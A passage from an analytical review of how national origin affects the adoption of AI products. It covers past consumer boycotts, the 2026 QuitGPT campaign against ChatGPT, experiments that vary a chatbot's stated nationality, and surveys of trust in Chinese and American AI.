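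These results are compatible, partly because the two studies cover different disputes. Davis and Meunier's work covers China and Japan only up to 2006, six years before the island boycott. The dispute in those years was milder, and the Chinese government tried to restrain it. During the tensions of 2005, China's commerce minister publicly argued against boycotting Japanese goods.

Trade totals also make real boycotts look small. Suppose that cars make up a tenth of one country's exports to another, and a boycott cuts car sales by 24 per cent for three months. Over the year the exporter sells 6 per cent fewer cars, but its total exports to that country fall by only 0.6 per cent. Most exports are goods that businesses buy, such as machine parts and chemicals. In a column for the Economic Research Forum, Heilmann reports that Japanese exports of passenger cars to China fell by 31.8 per cent,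 while exports of inputs and machinery fell far less than exports of consumer goods. The boycott reduced Japan's total exports by just 0.5 per cent, because Japan also sells to other countries.

Even the figure for car exports leaves out most of the lost sales. Fewer than 5 per cent of the cars sold in China are imports, so nearly all the lost sales were of Toyotas, Nissans and Hondas built there. Trade statistics also leave out downloaded Chinese AI models, so they would not show a drop if American firms stopped using those models.

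Heilmann found that the effect of the boycotts on trade died out after a year or two. Chen, in *Do markets overcome repugnance?*, found that Danish exports to Muslim countries fell by 31 per cent after the cartoons and recovered within 20 months. But sales of a particular product can stay low for much longer. *Micro-Responses to Shocks*, by Antoniades, Clerides and Xu, reports that Danish cheese's share of the Saudi market fell from 16.5 per cent in January 2006 to under 1 per cent in March. The Danish firms cut their prices, but by 2009 they had won back only 6.3 per cent.

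When governments join a boycott, a fall in sales no longer reflects only shoppers' choices. Many Canadians chose to avoid American goods in 2025, during the dispute over President Trump's tariffs, but several provinces also removed American alcohol from government-run liquor stores. Bourbon sales in those stores therefore don't show how many customers would have stopped buying it if it had stayed on the shelves.

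### QuitGPT

The closest AI equivalent to these boycotts is QuitGPT, a campaign against ChatGPT that arose from a dispute inside the United States. On Friday 27 February 2026 Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract because it would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. President Trump had just called Anthropic a “Radical Left AI company”. Hours later OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, with limits similar to Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). The campaign's Instagram account gained about 10,000 followers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon admitted the company “shouldn’t have rushed” the announcement and promised to amend the contract, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*.

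QuitGPT was therefore largely a domestic political protest. It is evidence that a developer's ties to a state can drive users away, but it is not evidence that people avoid AI from a rival country.

The best figures come from the app analytics firm Sensor Tower. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) shows that the jump in American uninstalls on Saturday 28 February lasted beyond that day. Over the four days to 3 March, uninstalls averaged three times their level in the previous 30 days. One-star reviews in Apple's app store rose by 775 per cent on the Saturday.

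In Sensor Tower's data, the number of uninstalls changes by an average of 9 per cent a day. IBTimes UK contrasted the 295 per cent jump in uninstalls with this figure, but called it an “average daily churn of 9 per cent”. That can't be right, because an app that lost 9 per cent of its users every day would lose 94 per cent of them in a month. Lee doesn't give the number of uninstalls, so we can't tell from the percentages how many people left.

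Actual use changed much less. The number of Americans using the ChatGPT app fell by 13 per cent on Saturday and by another 5 per cent on Sunday, but it was only about 2 per cent lower than the previous week, so much of the fall was probably an ordinary weekend dip. American visits to ChatGPT's website on Sunday were 17 per cent lower than on 23 February, but 23 February was a Monday, when many people are at work or school. American downloads rose by 14 per cent on Friday, then fell on both days of the weekend, and by Sunday were about 6 per cent below Thursday's level. Worldwide, the number of people using the app rose by 3 per cent on Monday 2 March.

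Claude's gains were large relative to its size. Its American downloads doubled in two days, and on 2 March they overtook ChatGPT's for the first time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) took this as a sign that “consumers have already spoken”. Claude had already climbed roughly a hundred places in Apple's American rankings between 28 January and 22 February, so some of the momentum predated the surge. Its daily users in the United States rose by about 27 per cent over three days, but ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. If that ratio also held in the United States, Claude's new daily users would equal less than half of one per cent of ChatGPT's daily users.

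Sensor Tower's figures stop on 3 March, with uninstalls still rising, so we can't tell from them how long the change lasted. Uninstalling an app also doesn't cancel a subscription or stop anyone from using the website. The campaign clearly led some Americans to uninstall the app that weekend, but these figures don't show that OpenAI lost a noticeable share of its users as a result.

### How AI compares with these goods

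A chatbot app resembles the goods that lost the most sales in these boycotts, because it has a well-known name that people associate with a country. A model that a company uses through an API is more like a machine part, and firms that depended on Japanese or Danish inputs mostly kept buying them. If AI follows the same pattern, a boycott of Chinese AI in the United States would reduce downloads of DeepSeek's app well before it affected the software companies that build on Chinese models.

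The Chinese car market suggests that a product's brand name matters more to buyers than where it is made. Running a Chinese model on American servers may therefore do little to win over people who object to China itself. Selling the model under an American name could do more, as long as customers don't find out the model is Chinese.

Neighbours and vandals can see a car but mostly can't see which chatbot someone uses, so the huge fall in Japanese car sales is a poor guide to how far a chatbot's use might fall, even among equally angry people. Sales of shampoo with French-sounding brand names may be a better guide because people use shampoo at home, although shampoo costs money and most chatbots have a free version.

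People also choose an AI model far more often than they choose a car. A driver who buys a Volkswagen instead of a Toyota in protest won't need another car for years, while someone who deletes ChatGPT can reinstall it a few days later, or use both it and Claude. This should make losses shorter, but it doesn't guarantee a recovery. People buy cheese often too, and the Danish brands in Saudi Arabia were still far below their old share three years later.

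AI use is also growing and changing much faster than wine sales ever did. French wine's decline made a boycott look more effective than it was, whereas rapid growth in AI use could hide a real boycott because the number of users keeps rising anyway. New models, price cuts and the start of the school year can all change usage within days, much as Christmas changes champagne sales. A before-and-after comparison of one AI service is therefore weak evidence unless it also covers similar services over the same weeks.

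## Experiments that change the stated nationality of an AI

If researchers assign origin labels to the same AI at random, price, quality and the time of year are the same for every group, and any difference beyond chance comes from the label. This makes experiments much better than sales data at isolating the effect of nationality. But participants usually don't get to choose an AI and keep using it, which is what diffusion consists of.

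### One chatbot with two nationalities

Liu and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments from 14 to 19 April 2026. They recruited a sample of American adults online that matched the US population by age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant gave an opinion on one of two statements, “Some Government Surveillance is Necessary for National Security” or “Social Media Makes People Stupid”. Participants then read about a new model, either DiscoveryAI from an American company or ZhengheAI from a Chinese one. The descriptions differed only in the model's name and nationality. After rating how much they trusted the model, participants debated the statement with it for three rounds. Both models were in fact GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to argue against the participant's opinion.

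The chatbot raised participants' average agreement with its side from 25.4 to 35.8 on a scale from 0 to 100, a shift of 0.59 standard deviations (Cohen's d). The label made no detectable difference to the shift.

The transcripts look much the same in both groups. Another model, GPT-5.5, rated all 1,209 messages from participants without being shown which label each participant had seen. Participants moved towards the chatbot's position at the same pace in both groups, and made about three times as many concessions in later rounds as in the first. They insulted the chatbot or its origin in only 4 of 543 messages to the "American" chatbot and 6 of 666 to the "Chinese" one.

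Liu and colleagues predicted that labeling the chatbot Chinese would make it less persuasive, especially to people high in collective narcissism, which combines a belief in the greatness of one's own nation with sensitivity to criticism of it. These people did change their minds less than others, but they resisted the chatbot just as much when it was labeled American.

The researchers excluded 40 people who could not recall the model's name or country afterwards. This should have made an effect easier to find, because someone who has forgotten a label can hardly react to it. People outside an experiment are probably less attentive. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German experiment in which only about 42 per cent of those who read a text labelled as AI-generated reported seeing any mention of a source.

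Excluding people after they have seen the label can also make the groups less comparable. Judging from the message counts, 222 people remained in the Chinese group and 181 in the American one. Random assignment would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty, so it may be due to chance, or more people may have forgotten the American label.

### How small an effect the experiment could rule out

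A small experiment can easily miss a real effect, so failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists. Liu and colleagues therefore added an equivalence test. They first set a bound of d = ±0.28 and treated any smaller difference as negligible. They then tested whether the data were inconsistent both with a difference of +0.28 or more and with one of −0.28 or less. The data were inconsistent with both (p = .037, below the usual threshold of .05), so the true difference is probably negligible.

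The bound is fairly wide, however. Judging from the published statistics, individual shifts had a standard deviation of about 18 points, so 0.28 standard deviations is about 5 points on the 100-point scale. The average shift was only 10.4 points, so the test makes it unlikely that the Chinese label cut the chatbot's persuasiveness by half, but does not by itself exclude a cut of a quarter. Liu and colleagues chose 0.28 because it was the smallest effect their sample could reliably detect, but a smaller effect could still matter.

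They also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were about 12 times as likely if the label had no effect as if it had some effect. But "some effect" includes large effects, which fit these data badly, so the evidence against a small effect alone would be weaker. The Bayes factor was only 3.5 among people who discussed surveillance, the topic on which one would most expect a Chinese label to matter, compared with 14 among those who discussed social media.

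### Human-like and functionality trust

Participants expressed human-like trust by agreeing, for example, that the model “likely cares about our well-being”. Liu and colleagues use the term “functionality trust” for trust in the model's competence.

The Chinese label lowered human-like trust by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the American label. A random person from the American-label group would show more of this trust than a random person from the Chinese-label group about 57% of the time. Functionality trust was almost identical in the two groups. The Bayes factor was 20 in favour of no difference, about the highest this method can give with 403 people.

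The trust effect of 0.26 is smaller than the 0.28 that the researchers treated as negligible for persuasion. It would be inconsistent to call the trust effect real while concluding from the persuasion result that the label does nothing.

Participants rated their trust before using the chatbot, so these ratings reflect expectations. Afterwards they rated only its objectivity, so we don't know whether the conversation eliminated the difference in trust between the two groups. The groups' objectivity ratings did not differ significantly, though the equivalence test narrowly missed significance (p = .063).

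Which kind of trust matters presumably depends on what people want from an AI. A programmer can check whether code runs and may not care about the model's benevolence, but someone asking for advice about a divorce might. If so, a Chinese label would discourage personal use more than professional use, but the experiment did not test this.

Among the people who debated surveillance with the "Chinese" chatbot, those with more functionality trust moved further towards its position, but, oddly, those with more human-like trust moved less. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who thought of the chatbot as having sincere intentions also thought of it as serving China, though they present this only as a hypothesis. The pattern appeared in one of four groups, in an analysis they ran after their planned one had failed, so it may well be noise.

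### A nationality is not an accusation

The description of ZhengheAI praised the model as being at "the forefront of technological achievement" in Chinese AI and did not mention the Communist Party, propaganda or where user data goes. It labeled the model's origin with hardly any geopolitical framing. American politicians speak much more harshly to voters about Chinese AI, and an experiment with a harsher message got a different result.

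DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial. Before the conversation, some participants read a message saying that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources close to the party they opposed. The strongest version of the message added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. This version reduced persuasion by 28 per cent compared with no message (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 40) and made people write and argue more. Of those who saw no message, 34 per cent completely abandoned their original belief, compared with 22 per cent of those who saw the strongest version.

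The message also made people less willing to use AI again to challenge their political and economic opinions (by 0.20 standard deviations) and less trusting of AI chatbots to provide reliable information (by 0.10 standard deviations).

Liu and colleagues suggest that their result differed because Americans feel more strongly about the opposing party than about China. This may be true, but there are two simpler explanations. First, a 28 per cent cut in their experiment would have been about 3 points, well within their 5-point bound, so the two results may not conflict. Second, DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that the chatbot was biased against them, while Liu and colleagues told people only where it came from. Testing whether hostility to China is weaker would require telling Americans that a Chinese model's training data favoured Beijing, and comparing the effect with that of the partisan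 message.

The choice of topics and model may also have hidden an effect. China has an obvious stake in what Americans think about Taiwan, but not in whether they think social media makes people stupid. GPT-4o also argued politely and in a style that may be familiar to Americans. A real Chinese model might not sound very different, since *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) found that DeepSeek's models gave answers closer to American than to Chinese cultural values. But its answers about politics could still confirm a user's suspicions. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025), an audit of four leading models, found that DeepSeek's model favoured China, although it also rated some Western leaders highly.

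### Reminders of rivalry

The political scientist Edmund Cheng has tested something closer to geopolitical framing, apparently in China. In one experiment in *One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, techno-nationalist threat signals, which present foreign technology as a danger to the nation, significantly lowered positive feelings towards a foreign AI system. Another described an identical model, with the same performance, as the product of the participants' own country, a rival power or an international open-source community. Cheng concludes that people judge AI partly by its geopolitical identity. The abstract reports no effect sizes, and feelings about an AI may not predict who uses it.

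The open-source label makes this design more informative than a comparison of home and rival alone. Suppose people rate the domestic model at 7 out of 10 and the rival's at 5. If they also give the open-source model 7, they are penalising the rival, as consumer animosity predicts. If they give it 5, they are favouring their own country, which looks more like ethnocentrism. Liu and colleagues used only an American and a Chinese label, so their experiment can't separate animosity from ethnocentrism.

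Cheng also analysed social media posts and found that stories of victimhood spread from discussions of a domestic hardware company under sanctions, presumably Huawei, to judgments of a foreign AI system. People discussed a domestic AI system in terms of breakthroughs and national pride. *ChatGPT, A New Battlefield of Techno-Nationalism in China*, an earlier conference paper by Dong, Walker and colleagues, including Cheng (2025), reported that people who saw ChatGPT as a field of national competition reacted more emotionally, and to more than its functions.

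Rivalry can also make domestic companies more attractive. In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025) reminded randomly chosen Chinese internet users of either the AI competition with the United States or American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. Both reminders made people more willing to share personal data with private companies. The increase was concentrated among men and college-educated people, which the researchers attribute to nationalism. The reminders also strengthened the belief that Chinese companies need data to compete in AI.

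Larsen et al. (2021) registered the experiment in *Tech Competition, Nationalism, and Data Privacy Perception*, with 2,400 participants planned for mid-2021, before ChatGPT existed. But much of using a chatbot is sharing personal data, so the result is probably somewhat relevant to AI. In the simple model of choice described earlier, a foreign model loses the same share whether framing makes it less attractive or makes its domestic rival more attractive by the same amount, so market shares alone can't show which has happened.

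### Domestic AI for domestic questions

Nationality can also matter without hostility, because people may think that an AI knows its own country best. *The Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) reports four studies of whether consumers adopt AI-generated content. Consumers were more likely to adopt content about their own country if it came from a domestic AI rather than a foreign one. They had no preference when the content was about a foreign country.

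The paper attributes this pattern to a belief that domestic AI is better at handling domestic issues. Consistent with this, the preference for domestic AI weakened when the foreign AI had been localised, meaning adapted to the consumers' country. Hostility explains the pattern poorly, since someone who wanted to punish a foreign developer would reject its content on any subject.

This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that a Chinese label left trust in an AI's functioning unchanged. They asked about the model in general, and described it as suited to education, customer service and creative writing. An American could reasonably think that a Chinese model is good at all of these and still prefer an American one for a question about American taxes.

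*When LLMs Go Abroad* (Cao, Wang and Yi, 2026) compared ChatGPT and DeepSeek on Chinese companies. ChatGPT was systematically more optimistic, and its price and earnings forecasts were significantly less accurate. The bias disappeared when ChatGPT was given Chinese news. A Chinese investor who prefers DeepSeek for Chinese shares may simply be choosing the better tool, and a foreign developer could win that investor over by giving its model better local information.

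National feeling could still be part of the explanation. *National Identity Salience Increases Trust in National Products* (Chao, Wang and Chen, 2026) found that making people think about their national identity increased their trust in national products by leading them to favour their own group. Asking people about their own country might have the same effect, and a foreign company that adapts its AI may seem respectful as well as competent. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026), a survey of 405 Chinese users, found that those with more trust in institutions had stronger emotional trust in domestic AI, so trust in domestic AI may depend on more than competence.

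An experiment could separate these explanations by showing participants how accurate each AI is on domestic questions. If they learn that the foreign AI is equally accurate, a preference based on competence should disappear, while one based on national feeling should mostly survive.

### Support for restrictions

Zhang and Zu, in *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, asked about policy instead of personal use. In a pilot, 199 Americans read that the government was considering how to respond to an AI technology that was quickly becoming popular with consumers. The description varied in how advanced the technology was and what kind of country owned it. Participants then rated whether the government should restrict or encourage its use, with higher numbers meaning more encouragement.

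| Technology | Domestic | Owned by a friendly country | Owned by a competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sophistication | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Most advanced | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 |

Support for the most advanced technology was 0.9 points lower when a competitor owned it than when it was domestic. That is about 0.8 standard deviations, three times the effect that Liu and colleagues found on human-like trust. The estimate is rough. If participants were spread evenly over the six cells of the table, each average comes from about 33 people, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.4 points.

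Zhang and Zu theorize that people weigh economic benefits against national security, and therefore worry more about advanced foreign technology than about ordinary foreign technology. The averages fit this theory, but the difference between 2.9 and 2.6 could easily be due to chance in a sample this small.

The pilot's results are also inconsistent. The averages show more support for technology from friendly countries than from competitors, while the regression shows 0.30 points less. The two differences are so close in size that one set of results probably has its labels reversed. If the table above is right, the regression implies that technology from competitors without free elections gets about 1.05 points less support than domestic technology, while every other kind of foreign technology gets 0.4 to 0.5 points less. China is the obvious example of such a competitor. Zhang and Zu plan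 to survey 2,200 people in each of the United States and China, which should resolve the inconsistency.

Even a precise estimate would not show how many Americans avoid Chinese AI, because a person can use DeepSeek at home and want the government to keep it out of hospitals and power stations, while someone who never uses it may oppose a ban on principle. Public support for access restrictions affects diffusion mainly by making them easier to pass.

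### Opinions, persuasion and use

These experiments disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they measured different things:

| Experiment | What participants read about the AI | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Its nationality, with praise | Trust, then persuasion in an assigned conversation |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | That it favours the opposing party | Persuasion, and willingness to use AI this way again |
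| *The Domestic AI Advantage* | Whether it is domestic or foreign | Willingness to adopt its content |
| *One Schema, Two Verdicts?* | Threat signals, or one of three origins | Feelings and evaluations |
| Zhang and Zu | Who owns it and how advanced it is | Support for encouraging or restricting it |

Persuasion is the outcome furthest from adoption. Participants could not finish Liu and colleagues' survey without completing the conversation, so even people who would normally close a Chinese app right away had to continue. The experiment suggests that Americans who end up talking to a Chinese chatbot will take its arguments seriously, but it could not measure how many would open one.

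Stated preferences are closer to adoption, but they may not match behaviour when money is at stake. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither adviser's advice changed how they divided the money. The experiment did not involve nationality, but it suggests that preferring one adviser to another may not change what people do.

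Researchers could improve on simple ratings by adding nationality to an experiment like the one registered by Lee and Yang (2025) in *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*. They planned to show about 5,000 Americans ten sets of AI assistants each and let them choose one assistant from each set, or none. The assistants differ in monthly fee, performance, conditions of access and whether the provider is public or private. If some of the providers were Chinese, researchers could estimate the stigma in dollars. Suppose a Chinese label reduces an assistant's value by 0.5 on the scale used in a simple model of choice, and each extra dollar a month reduces it by 0.05. The label would then be as off-putting as a $10 increase in the monthly fee. The choices would still be hypothetical.

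### An experiment on free choice over months

To measure how geopolitical framing affects use, researchers would have to let people choose freely between AI models for several months and record what they do. Long experiments with chatbots are feasible. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and recorded their daily time with ChatGPT, which averaged 5.3 minutes.

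Participants should be free not to use the models at all. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), another 28-day trial, told people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, which shifted their later preferences even though they had not chosen to use it. Making people use a Chinese chatbot every day could similarly reduce the reluctance that the experiment is meant to measure.

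The app in such an experiment could offer two models of similar quality, both on American servers. One would be American throughout. The other would be an American company's product built on a Chinese open-weight model, so that researchers could describe it in different ways without lying. They would randomly assign people to one of four descriptions of this second model:

- It comes from an American company.
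- It comes from an American company and is built on a Chinese model.
- The same, with statements by politicians who call Chinese AI a tool of the Communist Party.
- The same as the second description, with the results of independent security tests.

Comparing the first two groups would measure the effect of the origin label, and comparing the second and third would measure the effect of geopolitical framing. The fourth group would show how people respond to evidence about security without political language. Researchers would explain the full experiment to all participants at the end. They could also randomly vary the second model's price to see how large a discount offsets each description.

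The main outcome should be the share of each person's messages that goes to the second model. Counting only whether people use it would miss partial shifts, because many people use several chatbots. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 users, the average respondent had used about two of seven listed models in the previous six months. Someone who reads an alarming article may keep a Chinese model but start taking personal questions elsewhere. With participants' permission, researchers should also record their use of other chatbots, since some would leave the app for ChatGPT.

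The necessary number of participants depends on how small an effect the researchers want to find. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, a common rule of thumb is:

n = 16σ²/δ²

Here n is the number of people in each group, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and δ is the difference to detect. Suppose σ is 40 percentage points, since some people will use one model for everything. Detecting a fall from 60 to 48 per cent of messages, as in the earlier example with a stigma of 0.5, would take about 180 people per group. Detecting a fall of 5 points would take about 1,000 per group, or 4,000 in all, and more if many people dropped out.

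Six months would be long enough to see whether an effect fades, as hostility to Chinese products did among shoppers in Japan. Some participants could see the political statements once and others every few weeks, since people outside an experiment hear such language repeatedly. Part of the experiment could run in workplaces, where everyone in an office would see the same description. If colleagues' disapproval matters, the effect should be larger there than among people who use the app alone.

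## What users say about foreign AI in surveys and interviews

Participants in most of the experiments reacted to an AI they had just heard of. Surveys and interviews can reach people who already use several AI products and can explain why they prefer one. But DeepSeek and ChatGPT differ in much more than their country of origin, so people can prefer one over the other for many reasons.

### Chinese people who use both DeepSeek and ChatGPT

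Huang and colleagues surveyed adults in mainland China online from February to April 2025. Participants had to have used at least one Chinese and one foreign AI product in the previous three months. Of 476 people, 405 passed an attention check. Participants rated statements about DeepSeek and ChatGPT from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements measured cognitive trust, the belief that a chatbot is competent and reliable. Others measured affective trust, an emotional bond with the chatbot, for example through people's willingness to share their emotional state with it.

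The survey also measured institutional trust with statements about the government and the Communist Party, including one that officials dealing with AI are trustworthy. In the table, "low" and "high" trust mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

| Type of trust | Institutional trust | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | All participants | 3.58 | 3.50 | 0.08 |
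| Cognitive | Low | 3.36 | 3.38 | −0.02 |
| Cognitive | High | 3.81 | 3.62 | 0.19 |
| Affective | All participants | 3.44 | 3.18 | 0.26 |
| Affective | Low | 3.20 | 3.11 | 0.09 |
| Affective | High | 3.68 | 3.25 | 0.43 |

DeepSeek's overall lead was small for cognitive trust (0.13 standard deviations) and larger for affective trust (0.38). Similarly, in the American label experiment, a chatbot's stated nationality affected human-like trust but not trust in its competence.

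Huang and colleagues propose that people who can't inspect a model judge it partly by the institutions that regulate it. In their account, people who trust the Chinese government assume that it supervises DeepSeek well, and may even see the chatbot's refusal to discuss some topics as protection. Those who distrust it don't make that assumption, and may find ChatGPT more appealing because the government restricts it. The results fit this theory better for people with high institutional trust than for people with low trust, who rated the two chatbots about equally.

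A single survey can't show that trust in the government causes trust in DeepSeek. National pride could increase both, and the analysis did not control for it. Access is another possible explanation, because people in China often reach ChatGPT through a VPN or unofficial copies of the service. One of the statements about cognitive trust was that the chatbot works with few technical issues, so a bad connection could lower ChatGPT's score even among people who don't care that it is American.

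The sample also leaves out everyone who refuses to use foreign AI or can't access it, and it includes many students, so it can't show how many Chinese people avoid American AI.

Trust in the domestic product did not come with hostility to ChatGPT. People with high institutional trust also rated ChatGPT higher than people with low institutional trust did, by 0.24 points for cognitive trust and 0.14 for affective trust. Some of the difference may come from people who tend to agree with any statement. But if loyalty to the Chinese government made people hostile to American AI, one would expect ChatGPT's scores to fall as institutional trust rose.

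### Why people in Shanghai preferred Chinese AI

Chen Qu and Wilfred Yang Wang interviewed 20 regular AI users in Shanghai between January and March 2025 for Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* Seventeen strongly preferred Chinese tools, such as Doubao, DeepSeek or ERNIE Bot, to American ones such as ChatGPT or Claude. The researchers recruited people through community contacts and an open call, so the interviews are better evidence of people's reasons than of how common the preference is. Even if the sample had been random, the true share among the city's AI users could plausibly be anywhere from 62 to 97 per cent.

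Some of the reasons users gave were patriotic. A high school teacher used Doubao to prepare lessons because it felt “like supporting our own team”, and was proud that China had its own AI even if it performed about the same. The teacher expressed no dislike of the United States.

Other users worried about their data. A graduate student found ChatGPT powerful but thought what users type might go straight to the US government. A product manager used DeepSeek for daily work because it seemed safer for company data, but sometimes used ChatGPT for more creative tasks.

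An office worker said that she could defend her rights as a Chinese citizen if a Chinese service misused her data, but that she wouldn't know “which number to call” if the data leaked to the United States. This concern about legal recourse would apply equally to a service from a friendly country. She also doubted that foreign AI could speak Chinese “in the deeper sense”, which for her included understanding Chinese society.

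A foreign developer could respond to most of these concerns by storing data in China, opening a local complaints office or improving its model's Chinese, but these steps probably wouldn't win over the teacher.

Some people used foreign AI because it was foreign. The graduate student who feared the US government used ChatGPT to complain about her university so that the Chinese government would not find out. A lawyer said that Chinese chatbots gave only template answers about the government's shortcomings, while ChatGPT offered several specific criticisms. A survey question about which chatbot people prefer would not capture this use, because the student would count only as someone who prefers DeepSeek.

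### Trust in governments and trust in chatbots

Many international polls ask about countries rather than their AI products. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of people in 25 countries, conducted in the first half of 2025. It asked how much they trusted the United States, China, the European Union and their own country “to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively”. In the median country, 53 per cent had at least some trust in the EU, 37 per cent in the United States and 27 per cent in China.

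The market research company Morning Consult asks about products. In Laughlin (2026), in *The AI Trust Report*, it reports whether people trust a brand “to do the right thing”. They could answer “a lot”, “some”, “not much”, “not at all” or “don't know / no opinion”. Net trust is the percentage who trust the brand minus the percentage who distrust it. Comparing the two polls shows how little distrust of the American government tells us about ChatGPT:

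| Country | Trust the US to regulate AI | Trust China to regulate AI | Trust own country to regulate AI | Net trust in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 79% | 79% | 46% | +80 |
| India | 64% | 27% | 89% | +73 |
| Indonesia | 54% | 64% | 74% | +55 |
| Mexico | 24% | 38% | 50% | +48 |
| Turkey | 23% | 32% | 60% | +39 |
| Germany | 33% | 23% | 70% | +22 |
| France | 21% | 17% | 47% | +20 |
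| United States | 44% | 13% | 44% | +18 |
| Canada | 33% | 17% | 64% | +3 |

The French were half as likely as Americans to trust the United States to regulate AI, yet net trust in ChatGPT was slightly higher in France. Mexicans and Turks also had low trust in American regulation but high trust in ChatGPT. The samples may explain some of this, because Pew interviewed people face to face in Mexico and Turkey, while Morning Consult's daily consumer surveys probably reach mostly people who are online. The polls were also about a year apart. But from April 2025 to April 2026, a period that included the Greenland dispute, net trust in ChatGPT rose 4 to 5 points in France, Germany and Sweden. It fell 3 points in Canada, possibly because of anger at Washington, but it also fell 1 point in the United States.

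Poushter and colleagues' figures also help to distinguish hostility towards one country from distrust of foreigners in general. Americans trusted the EU to regulate AI about as much as they trusted their own country (43 and 44 per cent), but only 13 per cent trusted China. Ethnocentrism can't explain that difference, but animosity towards China can, as can a reasonable judgment about how the Chinese government would use its power over AI. In India, 89 per cent trusted their own country and 64 per cent trusted the United States, so high trust in one's own country is compatible with high trust in a foreign one.

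### What people think of Chinese AI

In Morning Consult's polling of American adults in March and April 2026, 16 per cent trusted DeepSeek, 16 per cent distrusted it and 68 per cent had no opinion. Among those with an opinion, about half distrusted DeepSeek, compared with about two fifths for OpenAI and slightly more than half for xAI, the American maker of the Grok chatbot, so American brands can become unpopular in the United States too. DeepSeek's net trust had fallen by only 1.5 points in a year, less than OpenAI's 2.2, although politicians had spent much of that year warning about Chinese AI. But because so many people had no opinion, even a large change among those who knew DeepSeek would look small in the total.

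Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Average net trust was +12 for ChatGPT and −4 for both DeepSeek and Meta AI. Only 20 per cent of people had heard of DeepSeek, so −4 among all respondents could mean −20 among those who had. In Argentina, DeepSeek's net trust was +3.

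People can also distrust Chinese AI while thinking highly of its quality. The consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China. In 11 of them, respondents saw China as the leader in AI, according to Dahlkamp's *People around the world see a winner on AI* (2026). The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports a clear majority in each of the 11, but the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* gives the figure for Canada, Britain and France as “at least 40%”.

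When Public First asked people whose models they trusted, people ranked their own country's first, then Japan's, with American models just behind. Chinese models attracted both strong trust and strong distrust. Neither article gives the exact question, but few people outside Japan are likely to have used a Japanese AI model, so many respondents were probably judging Japan itself.

Small differences between polls can change the result a lot. Just over half of the Americans in the Public First poll saw the United States as the leader, but in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), only 12 per cent of 3,488 American adults considered their country more advanced than China, and 36 per cent said China was ahead. Pew also offered "about equally advanced" and "not sure" as answers, and 51 per cent chose one of those. If Pew had made those respondents pick a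 country, about three quarters of them would have had to pick the United States to match Public First's result.

Americans' worries about China leading the world in AI may have little to do with AI itself. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that people who knew more about AI were no more or less worried. RAND suggests the worry comes from a broader view of China as a competitor. If so, survey answers about the AI race are poor predictors of whether someone would try a cheap Chinese chatbot.

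### Why people use AI they distrust

The Public First poll compared what people said with what they used. Most people who distrusted American models still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Outside the United States, 19 per cent of respondents said they did not trust an American model. If most of them also used one of these three chatbots, fewer than 10 per cent of respondents outside the United States distrusted American AI and avoided all three. Some of those people probably don't use AI at all.

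How much people trust AI is a weak guide to how much they use it, even when nationality isn't an issue. Morning Consult found that the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 31 per cent in May 2024 to 49 per cent in April 2026, while average net trust in AI brands fell from 12.1 in October 2025 to 8.5 in April 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that Americans' use of AI had risen while their opinion of it had worsened. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 934 people in December 2025 and found that trust in generative AI explained only about 9 per cent of the variation in how often they used it, after accounting for age, education and other background factors. Lai and colleagues note that people may also use a technology because it is convenient, their employer requires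 it or they have no good alternative.

Some respondents may exaggerate their reluctance about foreign AI to make a good impression, a tendency known as social desirability bias. An American who uses DeepSeek for homework may not want to say they trust a Chinese company, and praising domestic AI is the safer answer in a face-to-face interview in Shanghai. However, the Shanghai interviewees still criticised Chinese chatbots, and people filling in an online questionnaire have less reason to impress anyone.

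Respondents' inexperience is probably a bigger problem, because country of origin influences people more when they know little else about a product. Most Americans have no opinion of DeepSeek, and many who do may never have used it.

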